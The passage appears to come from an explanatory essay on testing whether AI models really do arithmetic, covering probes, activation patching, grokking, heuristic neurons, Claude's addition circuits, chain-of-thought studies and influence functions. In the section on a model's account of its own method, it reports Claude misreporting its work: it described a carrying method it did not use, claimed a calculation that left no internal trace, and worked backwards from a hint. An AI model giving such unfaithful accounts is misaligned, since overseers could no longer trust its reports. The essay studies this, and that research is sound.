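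These complaints concern the exposition, and a badly written proof can still be right. Rejecting the results for their style would be a mistake similar to the one the crowd workers made when they approved ChatGPT's imitators for their style. According to the Information Age article, GPT-5.6 Sol labeled one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". Given the record of model graders, that verdict is a reason to check the proof closely but weak evidence that it is wrong.

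The model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and OpenAI published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but this isn't a success rate, because some correct results may have been too minor to publish and some published ones may be wrong. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also release the problems the model failed to solve, which would let mathematicians see where its ability stops.

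Checking all 722 manuscripts by hand would take specialists about 1,100 working days at First Proof's rate of a day and a half per solution, and longer if the manuscripts exceed First Proof's limit of 12 pages. For the results with Lean proofs, mathematicians can begin by checking the formal statements, which takes much less time.

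## Looking inside the model and at its training data

A system that answers 95 to "36 + 59" may have stored that sum, carried the one as taught in school, or used a method nobody teaches. If each method gets every two-digit sum right, no test on two-digit sums can tell them apart. Tests on longer numbers might, but a tester with access to the network can also look for the method directly by altering the network mid-calculation and seeing how this affects the answer. Researchers call this mechanistic interpretability. A tester with access to the training data can try to find the texts from which the model learned the answer or method.

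### Finding information and showing that the model uses it

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. To find out whether the activations contain a piece of information, researchers train a small separate program, called a probe, to predict it from them. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) trained probes on activations from Meta's Llama 3 8B as it completed prompts such as "226 − 68 =". From layer 16 onwards, a probe could predict the answer (158 in this example) with high accuracy from the activations at the last token.

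A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Yetman illustrates this with a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but only the information about the streets affects where its owner walks. A probe can also compute the answer itself. If the activations contain 226 and 68, a sufficiently flexible probe could learn to subtract them even if the model doesn't.

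Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information. Nikankin and colleagues ran the model on one prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and saved its activations. They then ran it on "226 − 68 =" with one component's activations replaced by the saved ones. If this makes 158 less likely and 38 more likely, the component matters to the answer. A related technique, ablation, switches a component off or replaces its activations with their average.

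*Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (Davies, Jiang and Zhai, 2023) defines competence in terms of such interventions. In English, the form of a verb depends on whether its subject is singular or plural, but not on whether a phrase like "a genus of apes" follows the subject. If researchers alter a competent model's internal representation of the subject's number, its choice of verb form should change. If they alter its representation of the extra phrase, the verb form should stay the same. This test makes relevant and irrelevant changes inside the network, rather than to the question as Harding and Sharadin's test does.

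A model may use a piece of information even when an intervention to remove it has no effect. Davies and colleagues describe a study that removed grammatical information from BERT's early layers, but BERT often recovered it in later layers. The researchers had removed only what a linear probe could detect, and BERT probably also stored the information in a form that such a probe misses.

### A network that learned to add on a clock

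Some of the most complete explanations of how a network does a task come from tiny networks trained on only that task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network on modular addition. In their main experiment, the numbers ran from 0 to 112 and then wrapped back to 0, so 100 + 50 made 37. The network trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions.

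The model soon answered all the training questions correctly but did badly on questions it had not seen, as a system that had only memorised the answers would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen questions rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network adds $a$ and $b$:

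1. It turns each number into a rotation. The number $a$ becomes the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$.
2. It combines the two rotations using trigonometric identities such as $\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$.
3. It gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct.
4. It does this for several values of $k$ and adds up the scores.

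The network needs several values of $k$ because any single value gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the correct one. The main network used 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With $k = 14$, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, and the correct answer scores 1. With $k = 35$, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five values count equally, the correct answer scores 5 in total and this wrong one about 1.4.

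Ablation provides the best evidence for this explanation. When the researchers removed these five frequencies from the network, its accuracy fell to chance, which is below 1% with 113 possible answers. When they removed the other frequencies, its performance improved slightly.

The researchers also measured how well the network would do at each point in training with only the five frequencies and without them. Both measures changed gradually, well before the sudden rise in accuracy. The network had first memorised the training questions and then built the general method alongside the stored answers. Accuracy on new questions jumped only after the training penalty on large weights had removed those answers. For a while, the network therefore had competence without performance, because the stored answers kept the general method from showing in its test scores.

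Other networks may learn the same task differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes follow-up work in which changing the training settings produced different circuits.

A method can also look messier than it is. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use all the frequencies at once, with no clear method, because researchers had analysed them with mathematics suited to addition. The version suited to multiplication shows that the network uses a simple method, turning multiplication into addition much as logarithms do. For example, on a clock with 7 hours, 3² is 2 and 3³ is 6. Adding the exponents gives 3⁵, which is 5 on that clock, the same as 2 × 6 = 12.

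### Overlapping rules in larger models

A network trained only on sums may not resemble a language model that has learned arithmetic from ordinary text. Nikankin and colleagues studied four such language models, Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, without extra training in arithmetic. They used patching to find the circuit, the set of components that accounts for most of a model's performance on arithmetic. In Llama 3 8B, a few components copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt, where the later layers build the answer.

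To check the circuit, the researchers replaced the activations of everything outside it with their averages. They then measured how strongly the model still favoured the correct answer:

$$F = \frac{s_{\text{circuit}} - s_{\text{none}}}{s_{\text{full}} - s_{\text{none}}}.$$

Here $s$ is the score the model gives the correct answer, relative to its highest-scoring answer. It is measured with only the circuit working, with nothing working, and with the full model. The average result was 0.96, so the circuit alone keeps about 96% of the model's preference for the correct answer, but it doesn't necessarily get 96% of sums right.

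About 200 neurons (single units of the network) in each of 16 layers were enough for high accuracy. The researchers matched 91% of these 3,200 neurons to simple rules, which they call heuristics. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and makes those answers more likely. Others respond when the first number is even.

Weak rules like these can together determine an exact answer. Suppose one neuron boosts results between 150 and 180, another boosts even results, a third boosts results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and a fourth boosts results that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Only 158 gets a boost from all four.

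Nikankin and colleagues then switched off all the neurons that followed a particular rule. Accuracy on the sums that the rule should cover fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, more than on other sums. The loss was partial because other rules still supported the correct answer. On average, more of the rule-following neurons applied to the sums the model got wrong than to those it got right, so its mistakes didn't come from a shortage of rules. But in total, these neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support on the sums it got wrong.

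The researchers conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm or memorised sums. The evidence against memorised sums is good. There are 501,501 additions in which both numbers and the result lie between 0 and 1,000, so 3,200 neurons that each stored a sum or two could cover only a tiny share of them.

The evidence against an algorithm is weaker. A single neuron in Nanda's network also responds to a simple repeating pattern in the two numbers, and on its own it could easily be mistaken for a heuristic. The algorithm is visible only in how the parts fit together. Nikankin and colleagues admit that they looked for kinds of rule that people would recognise, and the work on modular multiplication shows that this choice can matter a great deal.

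The models Nikankin and colleagues studied also read a number such as 226 as a single token, so they don't receive the separate digits that the school method works on. They say that models reading one digit at a time might use a different method. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small network to add six-digit numbers accurately and worked out its algorithm. They then copied it into a larger network, which they trained mainly on subtraction. The larger network used the copied parts for both addition and subtraction.

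### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's 2024 model, produced individual answers. Because neurons in such a model often respond to several unrelated things, the researchers built a substitute that approximates the model using 30 million features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing. They mapped how the features affect one another on a given prompt, then tested the map by altering the corresponding activity in the original model.

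For 36 + 59, the map shows two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives roughly 92. The other finds the last digit, using a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 and leads to an answer ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92.

If this is the whole method, an estimate that is off by more than five would leave the last digit correct and the answer wrong by ten. A pupil who forgets to carry makes the same mistake and answers 85, so a tester should look at sums without a carry, such as 31 + 52. The pupil would get this sum right, but a poor estimate could still produce 73 or 93.

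The last-digit feature also works outside arithmetic questions. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. They also found it active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes are numbered by years since 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Nothing in the citation asks for a sum, so a shortcut tied to the wording of arithmetic questions could not have done this. The model was evidently using this part of its addition method to work out the year.

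The same model sometimes reaches a correct answer partly by reasoning and partly by a shortcut. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it first identifies Texas and then recalls Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, it answered Sacramento. Their map also shows a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, which they call shortcut reasoning.

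### When the rules cover everything

Suppose a developer improved a model's heuristics until they gave the right answer to every sum up to 1,000. Whether the model could then add depends on which of the positions on capability set out at the beginning one accepts.

One argument for saying yes is that a method that is always right over the stated range gives a user everything a textbook algorithm would. The school method also relies on memory, since pupils learn the sums of single digits by heart and then follow a rule for combining them. Claude's last-digit feature does the job of one of those memorized sums. Harding and Sharadin reach the same conclusion about their forged vases.

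The case for saying no is that addition also applies to numbers above 1,000. The school method works unchanged on thirty-digit numbers, but a rule about results between 150 and 180 is useless there, so the model would need new rules for every new range. Nikankin and colleagues contrast arithmetic with a board game, in which heuristics can be enough to predict every legal move. Someone who cares about the inner process could add that separate rules happen to give the same answers as addition without capturing what addition is.

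The model can add numbers up to 1,000 but has not learned addition in general. The heuristics it uses indicate where it is likely to start failing.

Many other tasks have no complete procedure to compare the model's method with. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude short medical cases and asked which further symptom to check. Part of its reasoning often followed logical steps, but it also seemed to use many heuristics in parallel, some clinically sounder than others. Because doctors use rules of thumb too, the useful test is whether each heuristic relies on something medically relevant, such as blood pressure, or is only a shortcut.

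### A model's account of its own method

After Claude answered 95, the researchers asked how it got there. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the map for this longer prompt contained the same estimate and last-digit features as before. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, and learned to do arithmetic separately, without those explanations to guide it.

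A fluent explanation of the correct method is therefore weak evidence that the model used it. The explanation shows that the model can describe carrying, which is a separate ability. An explanation of a wrong method is equally weak evidence that the model did the task badly.

When a model writes a chain of thought before its answer, each step becomes part of the text from which it produces the next. The steps can therefore help it reach the answer, but they don't always. In one problem Anthropic describes, Claude needed the square root of 0.64, and features representing the square root of 64 were active as it wrote out its steps. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done the calculation, but Anthropic found no sign of one inside the model. When given a hint about the final answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate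 steps that would lead to it.

The method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so it might have missed a cosine calculation. The case with the hint is more conclusive because the researchers saw what the model did instead.

### Training a model from scratch

A researcher who trains a model from scratch chooses all its training data, and so knows which test questions are new. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models this way on two operations on strings of letters. One shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and write out the intermediate string.

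| Test | Steps and answer both exactly right |
|---|---|
| Same combinations as in training | 100% |
| Known operations in a new combination | 0.01% |
| One known and one new operation | 0% |
| Only new operations | 0% |

The last two rows show little, because a person who had never seen an operation couldn't apply it either. The second row shows a real failure. In one version, the models had practised both operations, each in first and second place, and only had to apply the same one twice.

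Zhao and colleagues then scored the steps and the answers separately. On new combinations that repeated one operation, the models wrote the correct intermediate string every time but almost never the correct answer. For example, shifting each letter of APPLE 13 places through the alphabet should give NCCYR, and repeating the shift should give APPLE. A model that falls back on a familiar combination will write NCCYR correctly, then move the first letter to the end and answer CCYRN.

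When the test reversed the order in which the models had learned the two operations, their steps were always wrong but their answers were always right. The order doesn't affect the result, so the models could keep using the one they knew. In these models, either the steps or the answer could be correct while the other was wrong. Zhao and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Lanham and others, which found that models often gave the same final answer after researchers corrupted or deleted some of the written steps.

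According to The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic over pattern*, models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, because they added or dropped letters to reach four. Meaningless tokens before the string disrupted them too.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training data, and they offer a theorem in support:

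$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected error on the test, $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is the error on $n$ training examples, and $B$ is the largest possible error. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. $\Delta$ measures how much the training and test questions differ, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. A new combination of operations has no overlap with the training data, so $\Delta$ is 1 and the upper bound on the error is at least $2B$, twice the largest possible error. Every model satisfies this bound, including one that solves every new combination, so the argument depends on the experiments.

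Zhao and colleagues report the same general pattern in models trained from scratch, which had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and in fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B. When applying the results to large language models, the difference in size is probably less important than the difference in the variety of training data. Training on only a few combinations of two operations does little to teach a model that operations can be combined freely, whereas large language models are trained on text that combines steps in a great many ways.

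Another result supports this objection. When the researchers added examples of the new combination equal to 0.015% of the data, the models quickly learned to handle it. So few examples can't have supplied the answers for all the other strings. As with the sixteen worked examples in base 9, they either taught a general procedure very quickly or brought out one the models had nearly learned. The study shows convincingly that a model can write correct-looking steps without using a general method, but it doesn't measure how often current reasoning models do this. The paper gives an example of a model contradicting itself about whether 1776 was a leap year. When a reporter for The Decoder tried that example on GPT-5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both got it right.

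### Tracing answers to training documents

Researchers can estimate which training documents affected a large language model's answer without retraining the model from scratch, which would be impractical for every question. These estimates go further than the contamination checks described earlier, which can find a copy of a question in the training data but can't show whether it affected the answer.

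The direct method would be to remove one document, train the model again and see how the answer changes. Influence functions approximate this without retraining:

$$I(x) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(x).$$

$\nabla L(x)$ describes how training on document $x$ pushes on the model's parameters, and $\nabla f$ describes how changes in the parameters affect the answer. $H^{-1}$ accounts for how the training process responds to that push.

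In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used this method on two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. Each mathematical question required two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line, or solving a linear equation.

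The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to a factual question, such as the height of the tallest mountain, 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. They almost never contained the answer to a mathematical question, even when it appeared elsewhere among the 5 million documents.

Different factual questions also relied on different documents, but in mathematics, a document that influenced one slope question tended to influence the others. For most slope questions, the 100 most influential documents included several that gave a procedure for calculating a slope, in code or mathematical notation. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures from worked examples and were not retrieving answers.

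This is good evidence of a general procedure for slopes, where one method has to work for many different numbers, but it is weaker evidence for the easiest arithmetic. One question was (7 − 4) × 7, and 3 × 7 = 21 must appear in many documents. If a model has memorised a fact from thousands of sources, no single source needs much influence, so recall could look much like a general procedure. A model that does learn from worked procedures could still learn only a partial rule.

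Ruis and colleagues tested the method by removing the most influential documents from a smaller set of training data and retraining a model. The model's accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random. The method is approximate because it treats the layers as independent and leaves out some of the model's parameters. The researchers also searched only a sample of the training data, so they could have missed a document containing the answer. Ranking all the data for a single question would take about as much computation as the original training.

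### Cost, access and easy cases

Circuit tracing is also labor-intensive. Anthropic said in 2025 that understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. Even in those cases, the explanations cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

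Automation may reduce the effort. *ADAG* (2026) presents a program that traces, groups and labels the parts of a circuit, and tests it on questions like the one about Dallas. Researchers working by hand had already found very similar two-step circuits for that question in Claude Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, neither of which is a reasoning model. A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers, and Anthropic expects that tracing such a chain will require better methods and AI help to interpret the results.

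Outsiders can study the circuits of open models such as Llama, but they depend on the developer for access to the internals of Claude or GPT. Tracing answers to documents also requires the training data, which few developers publish.

Researchers also tend to study problems the model already solves. Nikankin and colleagues located their circuit using only sums the model got right, and Ruis and colleagues chose kinds of mathematics in which the model scored at least 80%. This makes the mechanism easier to find, but a model may use a sound method on easy problems and something else on hard ones. To explain a failure, researchers need to trace wrong answers too, and preferably compare them with right answers to equally difficult questions.
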